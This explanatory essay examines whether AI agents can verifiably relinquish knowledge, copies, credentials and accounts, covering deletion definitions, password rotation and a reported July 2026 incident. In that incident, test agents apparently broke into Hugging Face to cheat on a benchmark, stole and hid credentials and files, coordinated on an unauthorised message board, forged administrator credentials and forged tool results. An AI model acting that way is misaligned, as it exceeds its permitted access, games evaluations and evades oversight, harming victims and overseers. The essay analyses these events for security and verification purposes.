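# Resources an AI agent cannot hand back: knowledge, copies, secrets and outside accounts

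## What it means to hand something back, and why deletion is hard to prove

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. The model reads a description of a task, chooses an action such as opening a file or visiting a website, reads the result and chooses again, sometimes for days. As it works, it picks up resources that belong to other people. When the task ends, those people may want the resources back, or at least want to know that the agent no longer has them. Some resources are easy to return, but for others it is unclear what returning them would mean, and harder still to show that it has happened.

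Suppose a wholesaler hires an agent, run by another company, to move its sales records from an old database to a new one. The agent finishes the job and leaves with five things. It has $180 left from its $500 budget. It has read the administrator's password for the old database and copied the customer list into a working folder. It has opened an account with an outside data-cleaning service under its own e-mail address. It has also worked out a method for spotting differently spelled entries for the same customer.

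The agent can return the money with one payment, after which the wholesaler has it and the agent does not. The budget was only a number in a computer, but a bank keeps the ledger, so the agent's own record of the balance has no effect. Similarly, the data-cleaning service keeps the register of its accounts, so it can close this one or put it in the wholesaler's name (whether the agent has kept another way in is a separate problem). No outsider keeps a register of who knows the password, the customer list or the method, and sending the list back to the wholesaler doesn't remove the agent's copy.

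Economists call a good rival if one person's having it keeps it from everyone else, as with a sandwich. Information is non-rival. Thomas Jefferson gave the classic wording in a letter to Isaac McPherson dated August 13, 1813, writing that once someone divulges an idea, "the reciever cannot dispossess himself of it" (the spelling is Jefferson's). Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, treat non-rivalry largely as a benefit, because many firms can use the same medical records or driving data at once and society may gain when they do. For someone who wants information back, non-rivalry is the underlying problem, because whoever returns the information still has it.

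An agent's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model responds. Doing a task does not normally change them. Its context is the text currently in front of the model, including instructions, documents and the results of earlier actions. Its stored memory is whatever the surrounding software saves and feeds into later contexts. A secret, or credential, is information that is valuable because some system accepts it, such as a password or an access token. An encryption key is a secret used to turn readable data (plaintext) into scrambled data (ciphertext) and back. The verifier is whoever wants assurance that the agent has given up the resource, here the wholesaler.

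### Four senses of giving something up

Relinquishing a resource means ending one's hold on it. People use "relinquish" for four different outcomes, and an agent can achieve one without achieving any of the others.

Transfer means giving up the only instance of a thing, so that the giver no longer has it. An agent can transfer the $180 in this sense, but not the customer list.

Erasure means that no copy remains anywhere the agent can reach. Most people mean this when they ask for deletion, and it covers much more than the original file. By the end of the job, parts of the customer list may sit in a backup, a search index, the agent's context and a summary the agent wrote for itself. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that deletion takes no effort in a system where nothing persists. In an agent that runs continuously, a request to forget has to cover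 everything derived from the original data. Otherwise the agent still has the information and has only lost its usual way of looking it up.

Counterfactual equivalence means that the agent's future behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a twin that never had the information. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) gives the idea a formal basis by comparing two worlds. In the real world, a user gives data to a data collector and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal world, the user sends nothing. The collector complies if its memory and everything the outside world has seen of it have the same, or very nearly the same, joint probability distribution in both worlds. Ordinary erasure can fail this test. If a server stores files side by side and wipes one, someone may be able to tell from the gap that a file was there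 and how large it was. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the twin criterion to running agents.

The clause about the outside world is contentious. The wholesaler's agent fails it as soon as it passes one customer's name to the data-cleaning service, however carefully it tidies up afterwards. Garg and colleagues accept this because a holder who shares data can no longer ensure its deletion everywhere. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that leaking a single bit is then enough to fail, which excludes every social network and messaging service from the start. Their weaker test is whether a simulator, given everything the outside world saw, can produce something indistinguishable from the collector's memory. If it can, the collector has kept nothing from the deleted exchange beyond what was available elsewhere.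 The wholesaler has reason to check both what the agent still holds, which the weaker test covers, and where the information has gone, which the stricter definition covers.

*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) distinguishes erasure from counterfactual equivalence in a working system. Ramesh added a component to the open model Gemma 3 that records which rows of its conversation memory belong to which exchange and, on request, excludes those rows from what the model can read back. The model then disclosed fewer deleted answers than when it was only told to forget. An attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the record, possibly because the exchange had influenced other rows before its own were excluded. The test set was tiny (at the 4-billion-parameter size, six of eight records passed the checks for recall and deletion), but one reliable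 difference is enough to show that erasure and counterfactual equivalence are not the same.

Lock-out means that the agent may still hold the information, but the information no longer opens or enables anything. If the wholesaler changes the database password and makes every system refuse the old one, which engineers call rotation, the agent can keep the old password for ever. Lock-out depends only on the wholesaler's systems, so the wholesaler can carry it out and check it without the agent's cooperation, which is not true of erasure. It does not protect the customer list, because a competitor could use the list without any system having to accept it. Lock-out also falls short of counterfactual equivalence, because an agent that remembers last quarter's password as "Harbour-Q3" is better placed to guess this quarter's than a twin that never saw it.

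### Three awkward cases

If an agent has an encrypted backup of the customer list on its disk and the only key no longer exists, the list has not literally been erased, because an encrypted copy remains. In practice this is strong lock-out, as long as the cipher holds and nobody has a second key. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encryption to locking papers in a safe. If someone returns the locked safe and never had it and the key at the same time, they have certainly given up the papers. But someone who returns a ciphertext may have kept a copy, which would work just as well as the original if the key leaked.

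So once the key is destroyed, what has to be proved is that no copy of a short string survives, rather than no copy of a large file. That helps if the key stayed with the wholesaler, but not if the agent ever held the key and the file together. An agent that works on customer records generally needs to read them in plaintext, so destroying the key helps with backups the agent carried without opening, but not with the material it used.

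Splitting a secret between two agents raises a different difficulty, which is deciding what counts as one agent. Suppose the secret is a string of bits s. Someone draws a random string r of the same length, gives r to agent A, and gives agent B the string s ⊕ r, where ⊕ means flipping each bit of s wherever r has a 1. Either share alone gives no information about s, because for every possible secret exactly one value of the other share would produce it, and all those values are equally likely. Combining the shares recovers s, since (s ⊕ r) ⊕ r = s. Agent A alone therefore knows nothing about the secret, but whether it has relinquished the secret depends on whether it can send B a message.

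This is why the definition of erasure speaks of copies "anywhere the agent can reach", so a verifier has to decide where that reach ends before testing anything. Two agents with one operator and a shared message channel are best treated as one holder. Godin and Lamontagne note a related limit in the stricter 2020 definition, whose guarantee extends to several data collectors operating side by side only if they do not communicate. Splitting a secret does help the verifier in one way, because if either share is certainly gone, the secret is gone too, provided that nobody has already combined the shares and recorded the result.

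An agent may also be able to work out a deleted fact again from public data. Suppose the customer list shows that a hotel chain buys its linen from the wholesaler, which anybody could infer from the chain's annual report and some shipping records. The agent deletes the list, but when someone asks about the chain a week later, it looks up the report and answers correctly. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts this as one of three routes by which forgotten information returns, along with the weights and stored memory. Under its definition, an agent has forgotten a fact only if the most successful way of extracting it, using any permitted prompts and tools, has an expected success below a threshold. The definition also limits how much the agent's other abilities may suffer, since an agent could otherwise pass by refusing every question. Both conditions apply within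 a declared boundary on what the agent may consult. If that boundary includes the open web, no amount of deletion will bring the expected success of extracting a published fact below the threshold.

Lin and colleagues also want the agent to lose the habit of seeking such information. For public facts, that seems more than relinquishment should require. A twin that never saw the customer list could also read the annual report, so an agent that finds the answer in the same way, with the same effort, meets the counterfactual standard. Godin and Lamontagne likewise let a data collector keep what it learned by other means. But the agent ought to lose its head start. If it goes straight to the right page of the report because an old note contains the link, it is still benefiting from the deleted list.

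The matching method, the fifth item in the wholesaler's example, gives the agent little more than a head start. Any competent agent could reinvent it in an hour or a week, and it contains no customer's name. Erasing every note about it would set the agent back by that hour or week. Whether the wholesaler has any claim to that saved time depends on the contract.

### Why questioning the agent cannot settle it

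For the customer list, the wholesaler wants "handing back" to mean erasure, because it has no way to make a kept copy useless. The argument that nobody can verify erasure has three premises.

1. Digital information can be copied without leaving a trace.
2. At some time while it had the information, the agent had access to storage that the verifier could not see.
3. An agent that kept a copy can give every answer that an agent without one would give.

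Together they imply that no exchange with the agent will show whether a copy survives. The agent may well have deleted everything and be telling the truth about it, but its claim is not evidence that it did.

On an ordinary computer, copying a file leaves no trace in the file itself. An access log can record that the agent opened the customer list, but it does not show where the names went once they were in the agent's context. Garg and colleagues conclude that proving deletion is "impossible in general", because a malicious holder can always make further secret copies, and they restrict their own framework to holders who honestly intend to delete. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) notes that a deletion certificate for ordinary data can show at most that one copy is gone. Information held in a quantum state is different because it cannot, in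 general, be copied.

The premise about unseen storage is easy to satisfy. It holds if, at some point between reading the list and finishing the task, the agent could write somewhere the wholesaler was not watching, such as a webmail draft, a free text-sharing site or a message to another agent. Watching the agent closely afterwards does not help, since the copy may have left on the first day. The premise would be false if the verifier could account for every place the agent could write to, from the moment it first read the information. One way to do this is to limit the total storage, and another is to run the agent inside sealed hardware, called an enclave.

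The third premise, about answers, carries the most weight, and it has a short proof. Call the agent that kept a copy K and the agent that kept none N. Let the verifier ask anything at all, choosing each question in the light of the previous replies. Before each reply, K works out what N would say at that point in the conversation, and says it. Every possible conversation is then exactly as likely with K as with N, so for any test whatever

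Pr[K passes] = Pr[N passes].

If a test can't distinguish honest agents from dishonest ones, and honest agents pass it 99% of the time, dishonest agents will also pass it 99% of the time. Making the test stricter would raise the failure rate equally for both.

It is far easier to prove that one knows something than to prove that one does not. Quanta Magazine's *How Do You Prove a Secret?* (2022) uses the example of a maze. A person who knows the way through can convince a friend of this by getting from one end to the other within a time limit while the friend looks away, so the friend never learns the route. The test works because a person who didn't know the way could not do the same. No similar test can prove ignorance, since a person who knows the way can pretend to be lost.

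Cryptographers have found one exception, but it does not apply to the wholesaler's agent. *Proofs of Ignorance and Applications to 2-Message Witness Hiding* (Deshpande and Kalai, 2018) starts from the same intuition, that a person can always feign ignorance, and then constructs a proof of lack of knowledge. The prover generates a hard puzzle herself, in a way that also lets her prove she does not know the solution. The agent received the password and the customer list from someone else, and the construction does not let a prover show ignorance of something another person has shown her.

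Real agents are clumsier than K. A model told to act as though the customer list were not in its context may let a name slip, and Ramesh's comparison suggests that a model simply instructed to forget something can still reveal it. Questioning is therefore worth doing, but it can only provide evidence that a copy exists, and it catches only careless agents. An agent can also avoid having to pretend. It can put the list in an outside file, clear its context, and schedule a job to fetch the file next month. When the wholesaler then questions the model, it sincerely denies having the list because it has no access to any of the names.

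Inspecting the operator's files and model weights directly, instead of asking questions, also has limits. An inspection covers only the disks that someone has pointed out, so it can miss files in unseen storage. Weights pose a separate problem if the operator has trained a model on the wholesaler's records. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that training can produce the same weights with or without a given data point. Training proceeds in small steps, each computed from a batch of examples, and different batches can produce almost the same step. A dishonest trainer can therefore replace each batch in the training log that contains the unwanted record with another batch that has the same effect. The log then describes a training run that never used the record but ends at the same model.

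Thudi and colleagues compare this to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. When a friend asks for a brick back, the builder paints it to look like somebody else's and leaves the castle standing. They conclude that an auditor cannot tell from the weights whether a model has unlearned the data, and can check only whether the trainer ran a particular unlearning algorithm correctly.

The third premise would be false if keeping the copy used up something the agent needed to answer. If a device with a known amount of memory has to fill all of it with the verifier's random data and then repeat that data, it has no room left for a customer list. Such protocols are called proofs of secure erasure, and they depend on a strict limit on outside help.

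A method of verifying deletion can work only if it makes one of the three premises false. The alternative is to accept all three and make whatever the agent kept useless, as changing a password does.

### Arrow's information paradox

The same problem arises when someone tries to sell information. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a paradox in the demand for it: "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has no need to pay. A buyer who has read a formula cannot hand it back as he could a coat.

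*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) summarizes the resulting stalemate as "I won't tell you until you pay" and "I won't pay until I know". *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains what this does to the market. Sellers who fear inspection hide what they have, so buyers offer the price of average information. Sellers of anything better than average then leave, the average falls, and the market unravels. Schlegel and Sun say this happens because humans cannot verifiably forget and software agents could keep hidden copies. The wholesaler has the same difficulty with an agent that has finished its task, but here it arises earlier, with a prospective buyer.

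The usual remedy is legal, through patents and non-disclosure agreements, but Arrow thought it could only ever be partial. Using information productively tends to reveal it. It is also very hard to define one item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar items, and the wholesaler would have this problem in claiming the agent's matching method. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that AI agents do the inspecting inside an enclave, as a kind of "ironclad NDA".

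The party that holds information may want proof of forgetting as much as the party that supplied it. Schlegel and Sun give an example, which they credit to Wei Dai, of a shopkeeper who meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at the same amount v each day, and the shopkeeper knows only that v is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day will charge 0.3 at first, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 again if not. The customer anticipates this. Buying on both days yields (v − 0.3) + (v − 0.6) and waiting for the second day yields v − 0.3, so only a customer with v of at least 0.6 buys on the first day. The shopkeeper's expected revenue is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. A shopkeeper who forgets overnight charges 0.5 on both days, has a one-half chance of selling each day, and expects to earn 0.50. But the extra 0.05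 depends on the customer believing that the shopkeeper will forget, and the customer can check the shop's records no better than the wholesaler can check the agent's.

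## What OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, datasets and code. OpenAI had given them a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and they were looking for ways to cheat on it. They took far more than the five things the wholesaler's agent picked up while doing an honest job, and they had no permission for any of it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

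Conditions for recovering the material were about as good as a verifier can hope for, because Hugging Face and OpenAI cooperated, each controlled its own machines, and both brought in outside specialists. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the fullest inventory of what the agents took. It lists every kind of resource from the wholesaler's example except money.

The agents are best treated as one holder because they shared an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used it, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The board held more than 70,000 messages and files and sat inside OpenAI's package store, an internal server from which agents could install software. An agent whose run ended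 on 12 July could leave what it had found there for one that started later. "Anywhere the agent can reach" therefore included the board, every machine that any of the agents controlled and every public site where they had posted.

### Copied files

On 12 July the agents took a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym. They downloaded it first to a machine that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud-computing company, and a few hours later to OpenAI's research environment, so at least two copies existed outside Hugging Face. On 13 July they downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and put a bundle of that code into Hugging Face's own cloud storage. An agent also took a 16 MB private CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and posted them in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Another agent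 copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

Neither company has shown that any of this material was erased. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the worker machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the affected cluster and its storage, which may well have destroyed some copies. But it does not say what happened to either copy of the 731 MB file, or to the source code. Hugging Face also cannot lock the agents out of the source code, because it is useful to anyone who can read it. The company can replace a password that appears in the code, but the agents, or anyone who has their copies, can still learn how Hugging Face's systems fit together.

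Outsiders have some of the material too. The security company HiddenLayer runs software that monitors public repositories, and it found two where the agents were storing tools and stolen files. According to HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), the software listed 544 objects and retrieved 510. The uploads covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted more than four days. One file held 55 configuration records from Hugging Face's internal systems, including details of how its automation service gets access to source code. Hugging Face had also sent every file in the two repositories to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and VirusTotal's subscribers can still retrieve them.

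HiddenLayer collected the files without a login and announced what it had. Any other visitor could have collected them without telling anyone. Taking down a public repository prevents further downloads but doesn't erase the copies people have already made.

The agents had encrypted much of the stored material, and HiddenLayer could not read that part. But the agents had chosen the keys, and OpenAI found that separate runs downloaded and decrypted secrets that other agents had posted publicly. The 16 MB archive may stay unreadable to strangers as long as its key is private, but Hugging Face cannot assume that the agents were ever unable to read it.

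The investigation also required copies. OpenAI preserved the files that the agents had stored in an outside account before removing them from public view, and it kept the contents of an earlier version of the package store when it took that version offline on 5 July. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 transcripts. Deleting everything at once would have been a mistake, because OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among the preserved files and realised whom to call. Preservation is compatible with erasure as defined here if no agent can reach the evidence store, but it leaves OpenAI with some of what its agents took.

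### Credentials

The agents began with 14 Hugging Face user credentials that somebody had already exposed in a public dataset. Deleting the agents' copies would have achieved little, because a twin that had never seen the credentials could have found them in the same dataset. The agents then took credentials from Hugging Face's production systems for the company's cloud services, databases, private network (VPN), code repositories and messaging platform, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. On 11 July, the first production credentials were on the message board 26 minutes after Hugging Face's server disclosed them.

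Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that by 16 July the company had rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and rotated the affected credentials, and begun replacing others as a precaution. This remedy, lock-out, has the best evidence of any, because Hugging Face runs the systems that accept most of these credentials and can test whether an old one still works. OpenAI provided a partial cross-check on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials in the preserved files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already rotated two of them in its own response. OpenAI does not say how many credentials it had found, or whether the others still worked then.

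Rotation protects only the credentials that are rotated, and Hugging Face had difficulty listing the ones that were stolen. It published a technical timeline on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services firm noze, reports that the agents had scrambled much of their traffic, so a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found four times as many after it reproduced the scrambling key. If the investigators had stopped after the plain search, they could have rotated every credential they knew was stolen and still left three-quarters of the stolen secrets working. Precautionary rotation avoids this problem because it covers whatever the agents might have seen, even if the logs don't show that they saw it.

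Some credentials expire on their own. HiddenLayer found a cloud credential that Hugging Face's provider had issued at 18:01 on 11 July and that expired at 00:13 the next morning, so copies of it no longer work. In the same public repositories, it found a database credential with no expiry date, which would work until somebody changed it. HiddenLayer reported both to the affected party but does not say whether the database credential has been changed.

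### The key that a different model found

The clearest case of the agents failing to give something up happened inside OpenAI, where on 13 July they stole the package store's signing key, a root secret that let them make valid administrator credentials for themselves. They used it that day. They also left an encrypted copy of the key, what was needed to decrypt it, and the code for forging credentials in a part of the store's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in.

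OpenAI did not notice the theft at the time. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running a different model found all three items. They decrypted the key and forged a new administrator credential, which the store accepted. In the same run, they gained access to OpenAI's service for storing secrets, and OpenAI's timeline for that day records agents reading 956 secrets there.

By then many of the agents involved in the theft had stopped running. If someone had questioned the second group on the morning of 19 July, its agents could truthfully have denied having the key. Unlike the agent with the hidden customer list, the first group did not need to schedule a job to fetch the files, because the next agents to search the cache found them.

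Erasure had failed, since a copy remained within reach, and so had lock-out, since the store still accepted credentials made with the old key. Replacing the key would have been the more reliable remedy. OpenAI found that agents had also sent the key to an outside site, so clearing the cache would have left at least one other copy, whereas a new key would have made every copy useless, including those that nobody had found. (It would not have cancelled accounts already made with the old key, which someone has to remove separately.)

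The agents' use of the key proves that a copy survived. The six quiet days before that were not evidence either way. OpenAI has since removed the package store from the research environment, so agents there can no longer reach the system that accepted the forged credentials. For those agents, this amounts to lock-out for the signing key. OpenAI does not say whether it has replaced all 956 other secrets.

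### Accounts

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 package-store repositories that agents had used for messages. These were among the easier items to handle. OpenAI kept the register of accounts, so it could delete an entry and then list the register again to check that it was gone. Removing the accounts was lock-out, with direct evidence for each one. Disabling the repositories stopped agents from reading the messages but did not destroy them.

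Closing an account keeps agents out permanently only if they cannot open another. OpenAI had already found an unauthorised account in the store on 5 July, taken the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Eight days later, agents had administrator access again. The agents also used a stolen key to enrol a machine they controlled in Hugging Face's VPN. Replacing a joining key does not by itself remove a machine that has already joined, so someone has to find the machine in the register and delete it.

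Outside the two companies, the agents mostly used accounts that belonged to other people. OpenAI (2026) listed four such accounts, each on a different service, in a statement published on 21 July and updated a week later. The agents used one account to relay traffic and stage files, used another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also tried to open their own accounts, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had not seen any of these attempts succeed.

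The appropriate remedy for a hijacked account is transfer, meaning that the owner regains sole control. Only the owner or the service can do this, by changing the credential and ending any open sessions. OpenAI removed the staged files from one of the accounts and committed to notifying the affected services. It does not report whether the owners have changed their credentials, so readers cannot tell whether the transfers are complete.

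The list of accounts may also begin too late. In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that researchers who had reviewed the activity found the agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts as early as May. OpenAI's August report records agents using six exposed user credentials on 26 May, partly to set up a relay on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has no evidence of a connection to the July attack. Anyone who began the clean-up with the July logs would have had no reason to check those six credentials.

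### What the models had learned

The model behind most of the attack was trained in May and June, while agents were exchanging notes on an earlier message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the package store in early July cleared that board as a side effect. On 8 July, agents running the same model created a new board. This time they wrote their notes in folder names instead of files.

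The agents had lost the notes but still did what the notes had helped them to do. The weights may have retained the lesson. OpenAI's monitors found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply over one of the training runs that produced the model. But the agents might have reinvented the board anyway. OpenAI believes that the habit began as a spillover from training in authorised teamwork, and Wijk and colleagues describe agents discovering one another on 8 July by noticing each other's downloads in a shared cache. Testing this would require running an otherwise identical model, trained without the board, through the same evaluation. Wijk and colleagues could not query even the original model. Counterfactual equivalence is therefore unproven, and the events of 8 July count somewhat against it.

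In May and June, the model learned a way of working, like the wholesaler's matching method, and that training could not have included files that the agents took in July. OpenAI halted the last training on the model and its derivatives on 25 July, and it does not say whether any training between the attack and that date used transcripts of the attack. If any did, some of Hugging Face's information could have entered the weights.

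OpenAI restricted the models rather than deleting them. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models and locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped training and running derivative models, which could carry over whatever the original had learned. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, that had been handling a little traffic. OpenAI had missed this checkpoint for six days, even though it controlled every machine involved and was searching for large files it had made itself. It is much harder for a verifier to find a stolen password in somebody else's systems.

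The checkpoints are now in restricted storage. OpenAI has removed the available copies from their original locations and begun changing the encryption keys. OpenAI imposed this lock-out on itself and can reverse it, and its rules allow models to be re-enabled under restrictions. Hugging Face can test whether an old password still works, but it has to take OpenAI's word that nobody is running the model. The only outside support for that is slight. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers had no access to the model either.

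### "No evidence of" and "shown not to be"

In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and hosted applications, and that its software supply chain "was verified clean". How much the first finding is worth depends on how thorough the search was. The supply chain finding rests on a test that could have failed. According to noze, Hugging Face compared its published software with the expected digests, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, and they matched. Changing even one character of a file changes its digest.

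Copying a file leaves no trace in it, so a digest can't show whether the agents copied it. Hugging Face could therefore prove much more about what the agents had not altered than about what they had not taken.

Refused requests are also good, though narrow, evidence of what the agents took. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, so the agents obtained nothing from them. But the agents got into one object that contained 136 keys.

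Hugging Face used network flow logs, which record how much data moves between machines, to judge how much the agents had taken from an internal database they had read. In noze's summary, these logs "rule out bulk extraction". Dubach more carefully notes that the finding covers the machines Hugging Face examined and does not mean that nothing left. In principle, measuring everything that passes through every exit sets an upper limit on what an agent carried away, which weakens the premise about unseen storage. But a limit low enough to rule out the theft of a database can still allow the theft of a password. On one occasion the agents extracted a pair of cloud-storage credentials from the pixels of a screenshot.

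For most of its negative findings, OpenAI reports only that it found no evidence of something, not that it did not happen. It "found no evidence" that any other workload ran a software image the agents had tampered with, and it has not identified evidence of harm to the service where they staged their files beyond the use of one account. Some of the underlying records are doubtful, since about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained forged tool results. Their review did not cover the extent of the compromise. The timeline comes from Hugging Face, the victim, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to it.

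According to the timeline, the agents reached five customer datasets, which noze describes as holding solutions to the two benchmarks. Dubach reports that on 30 July Hugging Face softened its description, saying only that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection to benchmark challenges and solutions. Hugging Face does not claim to have verified that every file was an answer key.

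## Secrets the agent has seen, and what changing them achieves

The wholesaler's agent can remember both the database password and the customers' names, but the password is much easier to deal with because the wholesaler controls the database and can change the password.

Agents can pick up secrets without looking for them. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read all the variables on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords. The owner cannot confirm that every copy is gone but can change the passwords.

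### Changing the lock and testing it

Suppose the wholesaler keeps the old database running. A billing program, a monthly reporting job and two employees all log in with the password the agent saw. Rotating that password takes four steps.

1. The wholesaler creates a new password at random, so that knowing the old one is no help in guessing it. For now, the database accepts both.
2. It gives the new password to every legitimate user. The monthly job is easy to overlook, because nothing goes wrong until it next runs.
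3. It makes the database refuse the old password and ends every session that began with it, since many systems check a password only at login.
4. It tries the old password at every entrance, including any standby copy of the database, and expects a refusal each time. It also tries the new password, because a server that has crashed refuses everybody.

The overlap between the old and new passwords helps honest users, but the agent can use it too. If the wholesaler thinks the agent may misuse the password, it should carry out the third step first and accept the interruption. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020), guidance from the US standards agency, similarly recommends that the owner of a compromised key revoke it and stop protecting anything new with it, though the owner may sometimes still use the key to read what it already protects.

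All three premises of the argument about deletion still hold, so the agent may well have kept the old password. But that password no longer works on the database for anyone. The wholesaler can check this by trying its own copy of the old password, without asking the agent.

The number of copies doesn't matter either, because changing a secret disables all of them at once. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report by GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, analysed data from 6,943 computers that attackers had compromised. It found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine places for each secret. Anyone relying on deletion would have to find every copy.

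Rotating the password does not undo anything the agent has already done with it. If the agent downloaded five years of orders, it still has them. The old password may also start working again if an engineer restores last month's backup of the table that holds the passwords, so the wholesaler should test the old password again after any such restore.

### What else has to be true

The wholesaler has to know every system that accepts the secret. If a forgotten test server has a copy of the same data and still accepts the old password, changing the password elsewhere won't protect the data. NIST says every organisation should have a recovery plan that includes an inventory of its keys and their locations, and that someone should check that every affected key is replaced. Sometimes no single organisation knows everywhere a secret is used. After the July attack, Hugging Face rotated its own credentials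 but recommended that its users rotate their access tokens. Hugging Face could have cancelled the tokens, but only the users knew which of their programs would stop working.

Replacing a root secret takes more work than changing an ordinary password. Suppose the wholesaler's login server issues tokens, short messages such as "the bearer is an administrator until Friday", and signs each one with a private key. Other servers check the signature with a matching public key and don't look the user up. An agent that has copied the private key can write its own tokens, and changing the administrator's password doesn't stop it. The wholesaler has to replace the signing key and make every server stop trusting the old public key. This cancels the genuine tokens as well as the forged ones, so everyone has to log in again. OpenAI had not done this for its package store by 19 July, so the stolen signing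 key still worked.

Replacing a key that other keys depend on can take much more work. A certificate authority is an organisation whose signature vouches for other people's public keys. According to NIST, someone who steals its signing key can create fraudulent certificates and fraudulent lists of revoked certificates. If the key belongs to a root authority, everyone who relies on it has to install a replacement, typically by physical procedures. If a system derives keys from a master key with a one-way function, an agent that has seen one derived key cannot work back to the master key, so the owner can replace the derived key alone.

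Even after routine rotation of a signing key, a thief may still be able to use the old one. NIST allows people to keep the public key longer than the private one so that they can check signatures on old documents. But someone who kept a stolen private key can sign a new document and backdate it. NIST's answer is to look for other evidence of the date. If a thief got the key on day 15, a message that the recipient has kept safe since day 1 may still be credible. A trusted timestamp from before the theft can also make a message credible.

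Giving a key an expiry date helps only if a thief cannot extend the date. *Revoke and Let Live* (2012) presents a key-management design for small devices in which keys expire, and proves that the system becomes secure again once enough time has passed after a theft. The thief cannot use the stolen key to obtain other keys or to extend its expiry date.

The agent must also have no way to read the new secret. If it can still open the company's password manager, or the mailbox that receives password-reset links, it can get the new password as soon as the billing program does. The company has to remove that access before the first step of rotation.

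Finally, rotation works only if the agent has not already copied anything that the old secret decrypts. A live system can stop accepting an old password, but an old encryption key still works on any matching ciphertext the agent has, because no system has to accept it. NIST warns that someone who obtains such a key may be able to read both past and future information encrypted with it. Choi, Durak and Vaudenay (2021) describe the worst case for cloud storage, where a client encrypts all its files with one key and an attacker keeps archives of files that the client has removed. If the key leaks, the attacker can read the removed files too.

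### Five things an agent might keep

The table shows how these conditions apply to five things the wholesaler's agent could have taken with it, assuming the agent has lost all other access.

| What the agent has | What the wholesaler does | What that restores | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| An API key, which lets programs use a delivery service | Gets a new key and has the service cancel the old one | Control over future deliveries and charges | Addresses the agent has read and deliveries it has ordered |
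| The key that signs login tokens | Replaces the key and makes every server distrust the old one | Control over who can log in, since every token made with the old key fails | Accounts the agent created with forged tokens, and anything it read through them |
| A backup-encryption key and a copy of an encrypted backup | Encrypts future backups with a new key | The secrecy of future backups | The copied backup, which the agent can read for as long as it keeps both |
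| A database password that an employee also uses for e-mail | Changes the database password and asks the employee to change the other | The database, and the mailbox once the employee acts | Any other account with that password that the employee has forgotten |
| The customer list | Has nothing to change | Nothing | The whole list |

The wholesaler can prove that rotating the backup key has failed by opening its own copy of the old backup with the old key. The agent's copy will open the same way. If the wholesaler re-encrypted its copy with a new key, the old key would no longer open that copy, but it would still open the agent's. Destroying the wholesaler's copy of the old key would not help either, since the agent has its own.

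The wholesaler can list its own systems, but it has no record of the shops and social networks where an employee reused the password. It can test the password on the database and perhaps the work mailbox, but it has to rely on the employee's memory for the rest.

Even the customer list may include secrets the wholesaler can change, such as the code each customer uses to place orders by telephone. The wholesaler can issue new codes and test that its staff refuse the old ones. The names, prices and buying habits will still be useful to a competitor until they go out of date.

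### When nobody knows that a secret has leaked

The wholesaler knows that its agent saw the password, but owners often do not know that a secret has been exposed. NIST calls this the worst form of compromise. The usual defence is to replace secrets on a schedule. For a cryptographic key, the schedule follows its cryptoperiod, the length of time for which legitimate users may use it. Replacing the key when this period ends limits how long an undetected thief can benefit and how much information any one key protects.

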